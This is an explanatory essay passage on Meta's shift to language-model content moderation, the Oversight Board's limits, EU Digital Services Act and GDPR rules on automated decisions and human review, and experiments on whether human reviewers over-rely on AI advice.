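The software in the cartoon case only repeated a decision that people had made. Meta now increasingly uses language models, which make a new decision about each post. WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* quotes Meta's 2025 claim that these models were beginning to perform better than people "for select policy areas". In March 2026, Meta announced plans to deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) adds that the company would rely less on outside firms such as Accenture, which supply many of its reviewers.

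The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, a summary of a Financial Times report, says that language models took over about half of all requests for human moderation in 2025. Meta planned to raise the share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. The newspaper expected this to save billions of dollars a year, though Meta said its reason was quality. Meta later told its staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark.

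Meta (2026) reported that in early tests the new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes. The company promised to use the systems only after they had consistently outperformed its existing methods. It said people would still make the most complex and serious decisions, such as those about appeals over disabled accounts and reports to the police.

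The announcement does not promise that a person will decide an appeal about a single post. The Colombian user lost a comment, not an account, so software might decide a similar appeal today.

The Decoder reports that the models learn from human reviewers' past decisions. Cutting reviewers could therefore cause the shortage of new labels that Lykouris and Weng describe. Meta could pay people to label random samples instead, but it would need experts in many languages to do this well.

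### What "13 percent fewer mistakes" means

As evidence that the change was working, Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that, on average, its new systems make 13% fewer enforcement mistakes than people and find 10% more actual violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*).

If both figures are right, the software improves both precision and recall, which would be a real advance because changing the threshold alone could not do that. But the statement omits the error rates, the number of posts tested and who decided what counted as a mistake. A 13% reduction could mean a fall from 1% to 0.87% or from 30% to about 26%.

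An average can also hide a group of users for whom the software is much worse. In this invented example, people make 50 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions in any language:

| Language of the post | Share of decisions | Mistakes per 1,000, people | Mistakes per 1,000, software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used languages | 90% | 50 | 40 |
| All other languages | 10% | 50 | 75 |
| Average | 100% | 50 | 43.5 |

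The software makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but 50% more in the smaller languages. Meta says its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, but that figure doesn't measure how accurate the systems are in those languages.

The total number of mistakes could also rise. If the software makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but decides twice as many cases, it will make 74% more mistakes in all. Some of those extra decisions may be worth it because they catch violations that nobody would otherwise have reviewed, but that doesn't help the people whose posts it wrongly removes.

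The figures may not have been new, either. Meta attributed them to its "latest tests" in November, but it had given the same 13% and 10% in June, when the Financial Times reported on the change. It seems more likely that Meta was repeating old results than that new tests produced identical ones.

#### The employees' account

Meta employees who spoke to the Guardian described the change very differently. According to Harrison Dupré, they said that the AI often removes acceptable posts and has trouble with nuance, particularly in languages other than English. Some teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half their former size. One employee tried to reach colleagues about a problem and found that their teams no longer existed. Another said that even users who knew someone at the company had difficulty getting help with a complicated case.

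These accounts are anonymous, come from people whose colleagues were losing their jobs, and include no error rates. Employees may also see a disproportionate share of failures, because nobody contacts them about posts that the software handled correctly. But the insiders who spoke to the Financial Times five months earlier made similar complaints, saying that the models still removed or hid harmless posts and that there was too little oversight for such a fast rollout.

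Meta and its employees could both be right, because the software might make fewer mistakes on average while the remaining mistakes become harder to correct. Meta's figures compare first decisions. They don't measure how long users wait for a correction or how many give up, and the employees' account is most specific on those two points.

#### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can check very little of Meta's moderation. Users know what happened to their own posts, and journalists can collect examples, but neither can calculate an error rate. That would require a random sample of Meta's decisions, including decisions to leave posts alone, and independent reviewers who know the languages the posts are written in.

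The best-known figure about mistakes in one language comes from documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which indicated that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. The software was older than today's language models, so the figure doesn't measure their performance, but it shows how far the results for one language can be from an overall average.

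Some enforcement mistakes become public because the affected account is well known. On 17 October 2026, a day of planned nationwide protests against President Donald Trump, Meta deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings, the movement behind them, then restored it and apologised. The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026) reports that a spokesman blamed automated systems that reacted to very frequent posting, sharing or commenting. In The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026), the same spokesman attributes the error primarily to a spike in the account's "reading" behaviour. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is more accurate without access to Meta's records. Neither explanation mentions a language model, so the incident is poor evidence against the new systems.

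Within three days, the Oversight Board said that the accounts should have been in cross-check, Meta's program of extra review for certain high-profile users. It said this would probably have prevented the mistake. Cross-check can work as a form of prior approval and would have been a sensible protection for No Kings, but it helps only accounts that Meta has put on the list, so a local group with 300 followers would still depend on an appeal.

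### The Board's work on language models

The Oversight Board had studied automation for years before Meta's announcement. Its *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* drew on the Board's cases about image banks and manipulated media. The Board has also begun to look beyond Meta. Bell (2026) describes this in *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* as an attempt to extend the Board's influence to other companies.

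The Oversight Board's four co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded to Meta's March plan within days. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they welcomed the possibility of fewer wrongful removals, clearer explanations and better moderation in neglected languages. They also wanted to spare reviewers from the worst material. They worried that language models misread sarcasm and coded language, invent things, reproduce biases and may not adapt quickly enough in a crisis. They asked Meta to publish its test results, including results for different cultures and conflict zones. Meta has since released two percentages, which fall far short of this request.

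On 1 October 2026, the Oversight Board announced a research project on how companies should use language models in moderation. The Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) asks for public comments on how the models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when software should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders could test and audit the software. It also asks what companies should tell users about AI decisions and how appeals should work.

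These are the right questions, and the Board is unusually well placed to answer them because Meta has given it early access to the new system. But that access is confidential. In the cartoon case, the Board knew how many posts Meta had wrongly removed but could not disclose the number. If the same happens with error rates for language models, readers of the Board's report will have to trust its conclusions without seeing the figures needed to check them. That would still be better than trusting Meta's judgement of its own software.

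So far the project has produced questions and some replies. CyberWell, a group that studies online hate, commented on the need to interpret posts in context and on inconsistent enforcement against popular accounts that repeatedly spread hatred. No final report appears to have come out by late November 2026, and Meta had not announced any change to its system because of the project. The company was still moving towards its target of 90% automation for some content by the end of the year.

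### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's proposals

Other organisations have proposed conditions for automated moderation that do not depend on a board. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, argued in 2020 that companies should treat the automation they had adopted during the pandemic as temporary. York and McSherry (2026), in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay*, accept that automation has become permanent and ask under what conditions companies should use it.

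EFF makes eight recommendations in the second part of its article. Six are mainly for companies. Automation should help human moderators, not replace them. Companies should disclose when they use it, audit it regularly for bias, assess its effect on human rights and hold outside contractors to the same standards. Users should be able to appeal and explain the context, and human moderators should decide those appeals promptly. In the other two, EFF asks lawmakers not to require automated moderation and not to dictate technical choices in order to favour or suppress particular views.

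Meta's plan conflicts most clearly with the recommendation that software should help moderators, not replace them. That recommendation is also somewhat at odds with the Santa Clara Principles, standards that EFF wants companies to adopt. The principles allow software to remove posts without human review if there is "sufficiently high confidence" in its accuracy, so an excellent spam filter could replace people and still satisfy them. The principles seem more practical here, since few users would benefit from having a person confirm each of the 5,000 daily scam attempts.

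The demand for human appeals has better support. In the cartoon case, reviewers corrected 210 of 215 mistakes. The appeals failed to stop further removals because nobody used them to correct the bank, so a rule about appeals should also cover what the company does with the results. EFF recommends regular audits, but nothing as specific as an automatic pause when users keep winning appeals. European law already gives users some of these rights, including the right to complain about a removal.

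### The case for and against the Oversight Board

The cartoon decision shows what the Board can achieve. Without it, the public would probably not know that 98% of the appeals had succeeded or that Meta had left an alert unanswered for a month. The Board made Meta explain why it refused to publish error rates. This is accountability by Bovens's definition, and not just transparency, because the Board could also reverse Meta's decision.

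In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the Board, argue that AI companies should create similar bodies because legislation is too slow. They report that the Board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and that Meta has adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations in whole or in part. However, they call the Board a work in progress.

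The 75% is the Board's own figure, and it includes recommendations that Meta adopted only "in part". Meta's answer to the first cartoon recommendation was also "in part", and it left each team to decide when to comply. The figure also counts a clearer sentence in the rules the same as the publication of error rates, though publishing error rates would do far more to let outsiders judge Meta's software. Even so, a company that wanted to ignore the Board could have adopted far fewer recommendations without breaking any promise.

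Critics can point out that the Board has made only 200 decisions since January 2021, about three a month, for platforms that receive billions of posts. Almost nobody whose post Meta wrongly removes will get a ruling, so the Board's role as an appeals service is negligible.

The Board's defenders would reply that it was never meant to correct every mistake. It chooses cases that reveal a wider fault, and one case can help thousands of people if Meta then repairs the system. This is fair, but it means the Board's usefulness depends on its recommendations, which Meta is free to reject. The binding decision applied to a comment with three views, and the Board could only make recommendations about the bank, its error rates and the speed of its corrections.

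The same limit applies to language models. The Board cannot set the threshold at which Meta's software removes a post, choose the model, or delay its launch until someone has tested it in Arabic. It can recommend these steps, but usually after the damage has occurred. The governing board in the Assistive AI framework would make such decisions in advance, and Wikipedia volunteers already make some of them.

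Language models may also make the Board's method less effective. In the cartoon case, all the mistakes involved one image, so Meta could find them together and correct them by deleting a single entry. A model that misclassifies Colombian satire would do so across thousands of posts that look nothing alike, so the appeals would not form an obvious cluster and Meta would have no entry to delete. One well-chosen case could still expose the problem, but Meta would have to retrain or reinstruct the model and then test whether the change had worked. The Board would need continuing access to those tests to know whether Meta had followed its advice.

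Events in Brazil in October 2026 show what a forum with stronger powers can do. Before the presidential runoff, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva's campaign accused Meta of suppressing his content in favour of his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Meta denied taking sides but said that technical errors had deactivated some of the campaign's advertisements. The Korea Times reports that the country's top electoral court gave Meta 24 hours to prove that it was treating the candidates equally. The National reports that the court also doubled a daily fine for failing to obey an earlier order. The Oversight Board criticised Meta over the same election, but it could not impose a deadline or a fine. However, a government could use courts with such powers to suppress its critics, and the Board has the advantage of being independent of governments.

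The Board is less independent of Meta. Yoshino and Lemos think that an oversight body needs irrevocable funding, members whom the company cannot dismiss for their decisions, and control over its own membership. The trust provides some of this protection, because Meta cannot respond to a ruling by taking back money it has already given. But Meta can decline to give more, and it has considered doing so. No public evidence shows that the risk of losing funding has changed a ruling, but members would have reason to think about that risk when they criticise Meta's AI, since the latest funding is guaranteed only through 2028.

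## European law on automated moderation and human review

Meta can reject the Oversight Board's recommendations, but it has to obey the law wherever it operates. In the European Union, the main law on moderation is the *Digital Services Act* (2022). It covers companies that offer their services in the EU, wherever they are based. Fines for serious breaches can reach 6% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

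The Act places its duties on "providers", which roughly means operators. It lets software make the first decision about a post, but people must take part in reviewing that decision if the user complains. The older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts some automated decisions about individuals and may apply even when a person formally makes the final decision.

### The statement of reasons

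Suppose an Irish user posts a cartoon of police officers beating someone, and a large platform's software removes it after mistaking it for a gang's emblem. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires the platform to send the user a statement of reasons by the time the removal takes effect. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, the rule or law the platform thinks the post broke, and the ways to challenge the decision.

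The platform must also disclose whether it used automated means to find the post or to make the decision. If software only found the cartoon and an employee removed it, the software made a recommendation. If software also removed the cartoon, the removal was automatic execution.

Article 17 also applies when a platform makes a post less visible, suspends an account or cuts off payments. It probably doesn't apply to a Community Note, which adds text to a post without removing it, unless the platform also makes the post less visible.

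Article 16 similarly requires a platform to tell users when it uses software to decide on their reports. These disclosure rules would make little sense if automated decisions were illegal. Article 14 does set some limits on the first decision, requiring providers to enforce their rules diligently, objectively and proportionately, with regard for freedom of expression. A platform therefore could not defend a reckless threshold merely by pointing out that automation is legal.

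The explanation must be as precise as reasonably possible, but Article 17 doesn't specifically require the platform to reveal the score, the threshold or the model. "We used automated means to detect and remove this post" might be enough to disclose the use of automation. The Irish user would learn much more from being told that the cartoon matched an image in a bank of gang emblems, and the platform's duty to give the facts behind its decision is a good argument for telling them.

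Platforms don't have to explain the removal of "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which is mostly spam. This exemption is sensible because spammers could use the explanations to improve their next attempt. But an honest newcomer whose post resembles spam is still entitled to an explanation, and a platform that relies on its software to identify spam won't know that it must give one. Stack Exchange avoids this problem by showing a notice when its software deletes a post as spam.

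### The complaint

Article 20 gives the Irish user at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. If the complaint shows that the cartoon broke no rule, the platform must reverse its decision without undue delay. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up.

The platform may not decide a complaint "solely on the basis of automated means", and qualified staff must supervise the decision. This goes further than Meta's promise about appeals over disabled accounts, because EU law also requires human involvement when the complaint is about a single comment.

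It is less clear how much human involvement is enough. An employee who reads the complaint, looks at the cartoon and decides for themselves would satisfy Article 20. Software that rejects complaints while an employee checks the monthly totals probably would not, because each decision would still be automated. The harder case is an employee who spends three seconds confirming the software's proposed answer. The article sets no minimum review time and doesn't prevent the employee from seeing the software's answer first, although people often follow such suggestions too readily.

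The article also requires the platform to correct only the decision that the user complained about. A platform in the EU could therefore restore the same image 210 times, as Meta did in the Colombian cartoon case, leave its bank uncorrected, and argue that it had complied each time. A regulator might reply that ignoring such a pattern is not diligent enforcement under Article 14. An explicit duty to recheck the filter would be much better.

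#### Enforcement against Meta

The European Commission has forced Meta to change its complaint system. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024. In October 2025, it provisionally found that users who appealed on Facebook and Instagram could not give their reasons or provide evidence. A human reviewer would therefore have had little more information than the software. Someone who had joked about themselves, as in the "europoor" comment, could not have explained that to the reviewer.

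Meta agreed to add a text box for explanations and let users attach up to three files. It also promised to let users reach its tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. On 30 November 2026, the European Commission announced that these commitments were now legally binding and that Meta had four months to carry them out (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*).

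This shows that the Commission can compel changes that the Oversight Board could only recommend, though not quickly. If Meta uses the full four months, users will get the text box almost three years after the proceedings began. TechCentral.ie reports that the Commission will then close the relevant proceedings, so Meta will avoid a fine that could have exceeded €12 billion. The changes concern how users submit a complaint and don't settle how much of the decision Meta can leave to language models.

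### Taking the dispute outside the company

If Meta rejected the Irish user's complaint, the user could take the dispute to an independent body under Article 21. A national regulator certifies these bodies after checking their independence and expertise. The user pays nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees and the user's reasonable expenses. If the platform wins, the user doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless the user clearly acted in bad faith.

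This arrangement gives platforms a financial reason to correct mistakes before a dispute goes to an outside body. But the body's decision isn't binding, unlike the Oversight Board's rulings on individual posts. The platform can also refuse to take part if a dispute about the same post on the same grounds has already been resolved.

A dispute body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 for a highly complex case. By then, the protest the cartoon was about may be over. The user can also go to court at any stage.

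Platforms must publish how many disputes went to these bodies, how the disputes ended and how often the platform followed the result. Publishing that last figure should put some pressure on platforms to follow decisions they could legally ignore.

### Published error rates

Meta was free to refuse when the Oversight Board asked it to publish error rates for its image banks, but Article 15 of the Digital Services Act makes some reporting compulsory. At least once a year, companies must report what they use automated moderation for, what safeguards they apply, and "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". They must also publish the number of complaints, the median time taken to decide them and the number of decisions reversed. The article does not require a separate figure for each image bank, so a company could report a low overall error rate even if one bank had a high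 one.

Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must break down their accuracy figures by official EU language. Readers could then see if a model was much worse in Maltese than in English, which they cannot tell from Meta's claim of 13% fewer mistakes. The breakdown would not show mistakes in Arabic, which is not an official EU language.

A reported error rate also means little unless the company explains how it calculated the rate. In this invented example, software removes a million posts in a year:

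| | Number | Share of removals |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic removals | 1,000,000 | 100% |
| Complaints | 40,000 | 4% |
| Removals reversed after a complaint | 12,000 | 1.2% |

Users won 30% of their complaints, but this doesn't measure the software's error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to complain. The 1.2% figure doesn't measure it either, because it counts everyone who didn't complain as correctly moderated. If only one in ten people whose posts the software wrongly removed had complained, and all of them had won, the error rate would be 12%.

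A company could make its software look ten times as accurate by reporting the 1.2%. Article 15 lets the Commission set templates for the reports. The figures would be far more useful if a template required people to check a random sample of removals.

Platforms must also send their statements of reasons to a public database that the Commission runs. Researchers can use it to compare how often companies report using automation. A statement doesn't necessarily reproduce the post, so the database is less useful for judging whether the decision was right.

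### Which duties spare small companies

The Digital Services Act exempts small companies from several duties, unless their platform has enough users to count as very large. EU law defines a small company as one with fewer than 50 staff and either a turnover or a balance sheet of no more than €10 million.

| Duty | Applies to a small company? |
|---|---|
| Describe moderation tools and human review in the terms of service | Yes |
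| Give users reasons for a removal or suspension | Yes |
| Publish a yearly report with complaints and error rates | No |
| Offer a complaint system with human involvement | No |
| Take part in out-of-court settlement | No |
| Send statements of reasons to the public database | No |

A small forum can therefore let software remove a post and reject the author's appeal without breaching Article 20, as long as it explains the removal. This makes sense for a forum with one part-time employee, who could not run a formal complaints department, but the author has as much reason to want human review as a Facebook user does.

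The exemption depends on the size of the company that runs the platform, not the size of the community. Reddit is too large to qualify, even for a subreddit with 300 members, but an independent forum with 200,000 members could qualify if five people run it. A company that outgrows the exemption generally has another 12 months before the duties on complaints and dispute settlement apply.

Closed groups may fall outside the duties on complaints and dispute settlement, which apply to services that make posts available to the public. According to the Act's introductory text, a forum that requires registration still counts as public if it admits everyone automatically, but not if a person decides whom to admit. A stand-alone diabetes forum that vetted each new member might therefore be exempt, even if a large company owned it.

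### When volunteers moderate

The Act's rules on removals and complaints refer to decisions by the provider and do not mention volunteer moderators. Reddit is accountable when its own spam detection removes a comment, but it is less clear who is accountable when a volunteer removes it, or when a filter removes it because a volunteer added "europoor" to a list.

Reddit could argue that such a removal is not its decision, because the volunteer is a user and doesn't work for the company. Article 17 covers posts that are illegal or break the provider's terms and conditions, but a subreddit's ban on memes is a rule that Reddit didn't write. Article 15 requires providers to report on the moderation "they engaged in", which might exclude moderation by volunteers.

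The author could reply that the volunteer can remove posts only because Reddit supplies the tools and allows it. If Reddit's terms tell users to follow each community's rules, breaking a community rule also breaks the terms. The author could add that a company should not be able to escape its duties by having unpaid people do the work.

This argument is stronger for Reddit than for Wikipedia. If every decision by a volunteer counted as the operator's, the Wikimedia Foundation might have to explain each reverted edit to the editor who made it, if it had their contact details. Its staff would also have to supervise the handling of complaints. A law meant to protect users would then transfer power from volunteers to the operator, even though Wikipedia works largely because volunteers hold that power.

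Responsibility should probably depend on who controlled the decision. A volunteer who reads a post and removes it under a local rule has made the decision alone. When Rules Hub removes a post, the volunteers have chosen the rule and allowed it to be enforced automatically, but Reddit's model has interpreted the rule, and only Reddit can examine the model. The company should at least have to disclose the automation and let users complain to someone who can investigate it. The Act's text supports this reading, but a court could reasonably disagree.

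Sending the complaint back to the subreddit's moderators might not satisfy Article 20, which requires supervision by qualified "staff". The moderators may be well qualified, but "staff" does not naturally describe volunteers whom the company neither hired nor pays.

Volunteers who run a forum on their own server may themselves be the provider. The Act covers services normally provided for payment, so a hobby forum with no income may fall outside it. A forum funded by advertising is more likely to be covered, though the exemptions for small companies usually apply.

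### When a score becomes the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the exception is based on contract or consent, the person must at least be able to give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Laws that authorise automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

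Removing one comment will rarely have a significant enough effect for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but permanently banning someone who earns a living through their account might. Article 22 also restricts automated decisions based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, religious beliefs or health. An operator whose software bans people because of their politics or their posts about an illness could therefore need explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

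For years, an organisation could hope to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having a person make the formal decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) made this much harder in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from Cloisters, a group of barristers, describes the judgment as the first ruling on the article's scope.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. The company disclosed her score and roughly how it had calculated it, but refused to reveal the individual factors and their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

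The CJEU rejected that defence. The German court that referred the case had found that the bank almost always refused a loan if the consumer's score was too low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22. Such scoring is therefore illegal unless an exception applies.

The CJEU's main reason for treating the credit score itself as a decision was that people would otherwise be left without an explanation. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring. The bank would have to explain the refusal but could not, because it didn't know how the score worked. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the obligation now falls on the company that produces the score as well as on the lender.

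### A board that nearly always agrees

The same reasoning could apply to moderation, although the argument below goes beyond what the CJEU decided and is not settled law.

Suppose a company's software uses people's past behaviour to estimate how likely they are to break the rules again, and recommends bans. A governing board of volunteers votes on every recommendation. Last year it accepted 990 out of 1,000, an overturn rate of 1%. Formally, this is prior approval, and people made every decision.

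A banned user could argue that the software's score was the real decision, because the software evaluated the user's behaviour, the ban had a serious effect, and the board almost always followed the recommendation. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets SCHUFA similarly, noting that human involvement at the bank didn't matter if staff nearly always followed the score. If the user's argument succeeded, the company would need one of the exceptions, and the user would have a right to know about the logic behind the score.

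The gap that worried the CJEU exists here too. If the user asks why they lost their account, the board may know only that the score was high, while the company can reply that the board decided. The author credit score in the Assistive AI framework could create the same problem if a board almost automatically deleted posts by people with low scores.

The comparison with SCHUFA is weaker if the board runs the software itself. The CJEU emphasised that SCHUFA involved three parties, and such a board can't blame another organisation or claim to lack the information. A court would then have to decide directly whether the board's approval contributed anything to the decision, and SCHUFA is less useful for answering that question.

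A high acceptance rate doesn't prove that the board is passive, either, because the software may be right 99% of the time. If the board read the evidence in all 1,000 cases and agreed with 990 recommendations, it seems wrong to say that the software made those decisions. But a board that read nothing could have the same acceptance rate, so the board needs better evidence that it reviewed the cases.

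The board could record what its members looked at and why they agreed. It could also test them with cases whose answers it already knew, as Valve could have tested Counter-Strike's jurors. If members missed the bad recommendations, it should treat the bans as automated decisions and give banned users the safeguards in Article 22, whatever a court might say about the formal vote.

The company might still rely on an exception, for example by claiming that it needs automated bans to fulfil its contracts with millions of users. It would then have to offer human intervention, much as Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires for complaints. Unlike the Digital Services Act's rule, Article 22 of the GDPR has no exemption for small companies, so if the argument is right, a small forum could owe a banned user a human review that the Digital Services Act doesn't require.

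### Proposed changes to the GDPR

EU lawmakers are now revising the GDPR. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes a package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to reduce the cost of complying with the GDPR, cookie rules, the Data Act and the AI Act. The Digital Services Act is not on that list.

The member states agreed on their position in October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, negotiations with the European Parliament would begin only after Parliament had agreed on its own position. The Council's position therefore did not change the law that courts apply.

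The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists changes on identifying people from data, excessive requests, scientific research and the use of sensitive data to develop AI. It doesn't mention Article 22, but the summary is short and may have left out an amendment to that article.

Changes elsewhere in the GDPR could also weaken the protection. *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe's Digital Safeguards* (Ponce Del Castillo, 2026) warns that people may keep their formal rights but find them harder to use, particularly if companies have to document and disclose less. The right to challenge an automated decision would be of little use to the banned user without records showing that the board accepted 990 of the software's 1,000 recommendations.

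## Experiments on whether human reviewers correct the AI

In experiments, researchers know which of the software's answers are wrong, so they can distinguish careful reviewers from those who approve recommendations without reading them. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, uses "over-reliance" for accepting wrong advice and "under-reliance" for rejecting correct advice. Reviewers who distrust every recommendation avoid over-reliance, but they also reject correct advice.

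### Moderation decisions with AI advice

In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) gave 450 people in Germany a simulated social media feed and asked them to report illegal posts under the right provision of German criminal law. A third worked without AI. Another third saw one provision suggested by the AI with a short explanation, and the rest saw AI arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with AI help got correct advice on one illegal post and deliberately wrong advice on another.

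| Form of AI help | Right provision, AI correct | Right provision, AI wrong | Median time, AI correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One suggestion with an explanation | 86.7% | 46.0% | 204 seconds |
| Arguments for and against | 82.0% | 74.0% | 236 seconds |

When the AI made a single suggestion and it was wrong, more than half of the participants chose the wrong provision. The AI's most damaging mistakes were near misses, such as suggesting the law on incitement to crime for a post that fell under the law on hate speech.

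Whether arguments on both sides work better than a single suggestion depends on how often the AI is wrong. If these percentages held in general, the single suggestion would lead to more correct reports overall when the AI was wrong in fewer than about 14% of cases. The true break-even point may be lower, because the 4.7-point difference when the AI was right could be due to chance.

Choosing the right law also didn't lead to milder action. When the AI suggested too broad a provision, 91.7% of people who saw both sides chose a severe measure, compared with 81.5% of those who saw one suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance. The participants were ordinary users who each reviewed two illegal posts, so moderators who see hundreds a day may behave differently.

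In *ComplLLM* (2026), 232 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The right answer was the majority view of a large group of earlier raters. Participants always saw how one demographic group among those raters had judged the conversation, and with only this information they were right 49.8% of the time. Adding a strong model's prediction did not improve their accuracy, which was 48.2%. Accuracy rose to 60.9% with the addition of short written cues, which another model had learned to pick out because the group's ratings tended to miss them.

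Good advice can also reduce people's biases. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 people to judge real disputes between customers and merchants on Dianping, a Chinese review platform. People without advice showed several biases towards the merchants, who had more power. Suggestions labelled as AI reduced most of these biases, but strengthened one and introduced another. The researchers had prepared high-quality suggestions from real moderators' opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have rejected bad ones.

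Studies of working moderators are rarer. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) found that structured explanations made moderators 7.4% faster, while generic ones had no effect on speed and were often ignored. According to ForkLog, 12 of 13 moderators interviewed by Bloomberg said AI had made their work harder. One said that it was wrong 80% of the time and that "we don't even look at its suggestions". If that error rate is accurate, ignoring the AI is sensible, but the company is then paying for suggestions its moderators don't use.

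### Telling good advice from bad

People can reject a lot of an AI's advice and still make the results worse. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right in 75% of cases, and participants overrode it in 30.5% of cases. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of cases and wrong advice in 9.7%, so people and AI together were right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if participants had accepted all the advice.

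Richer displays of the AI's advice didn't help people distinguish correct advice from wrong advice. With one display, participants followed 67.8% of correct advice and rejected 43.8% of wrong advice. With another, they followed 77.4% and rejected 35.4%. The second display made participants more likely to follow the AI's advice, whether or not it was correct.

Other experiments found stronger over-reliance. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes a hiring test in which people showed little bias without advice but followed severely biased recommendations about 90% of the time. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) used questions on which the model had low confidence, the kind that a moderation system would send to a person. One form of AI help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the model had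 answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could have been due to chance.

AI advice can also make people less willing to admit doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got fewer right. Rewards for accuracy restored some of their caution, but not all of it. This matters for any system that relies on moderators to pass along the cases they are unsure about, as Koshy and colleagues do with Venire's panels.

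The best evidence that reviewers can correct an AI comes from law. Courts issue default judgments against defendants who don't respond. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested people who checked whether requests for these judgments met the legal requirements. People working alone did worse than the AI on every requirement. With its help, they caught most, but not all, of its wrong recommendations, and good advice helped them more than bad advice hurt them. On most requirements, they did better than the AI alone.

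One possible reason for the difference is that a reviewer can check a legal requirement against the documents in the file but has no such document for deciding whether a comment is toxic. If this is right, human review should work better for a rule against posting someone's address than for a rule against incivility.

### Explanations, order and time pressure

Adding explanations to an AI's recommendations often fails to reduce over-reliance on them. *From Text to Trust* (2025) added analyses written by a language model to another model's recommendations and found no significant change in accuracy or reliance.

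Showing reviewers the evidence without the AI's verdict may work better. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims with different parts of an AI assistant's output. Seeing the assistant's judgement helped them when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong. Seeing only the search results and the evidence it had selected also helped when the assistant was right, but did no harm when it was wrong. A moderation tool could similarly show the relevant rule, the thread and the user's history without a recommended action.

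Another option is to ask reviewers for their own decision before showing them the AI's. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people in Spain read witness statements and judge whether defendants were guilty. In the first of two experiments, 150 people judged three cases, and in the third, the supposed AI's advice contradicted the statements. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when people saw it before making a judgement. Agudo and colleagues also describe an experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which people who made their own prediction, then saw the algorithm's and revised theirs, were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's prediction first.

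AI can act as a critic. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (2025) tested this on notes like those on X. People wrote a note, received feedback that supported, opposed or restated it, and then revised it. As the title suggests, the benefit came from engaging with objections.

Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation takes time, which moderators often lack. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites a study in which people under time pressure were faster, and about as accurate, when they saw the recommendation first. But it also cites one in which people with more time were more likely to switch to the AI's answer, so more time doesn't necessarily make people rely less on the AI.

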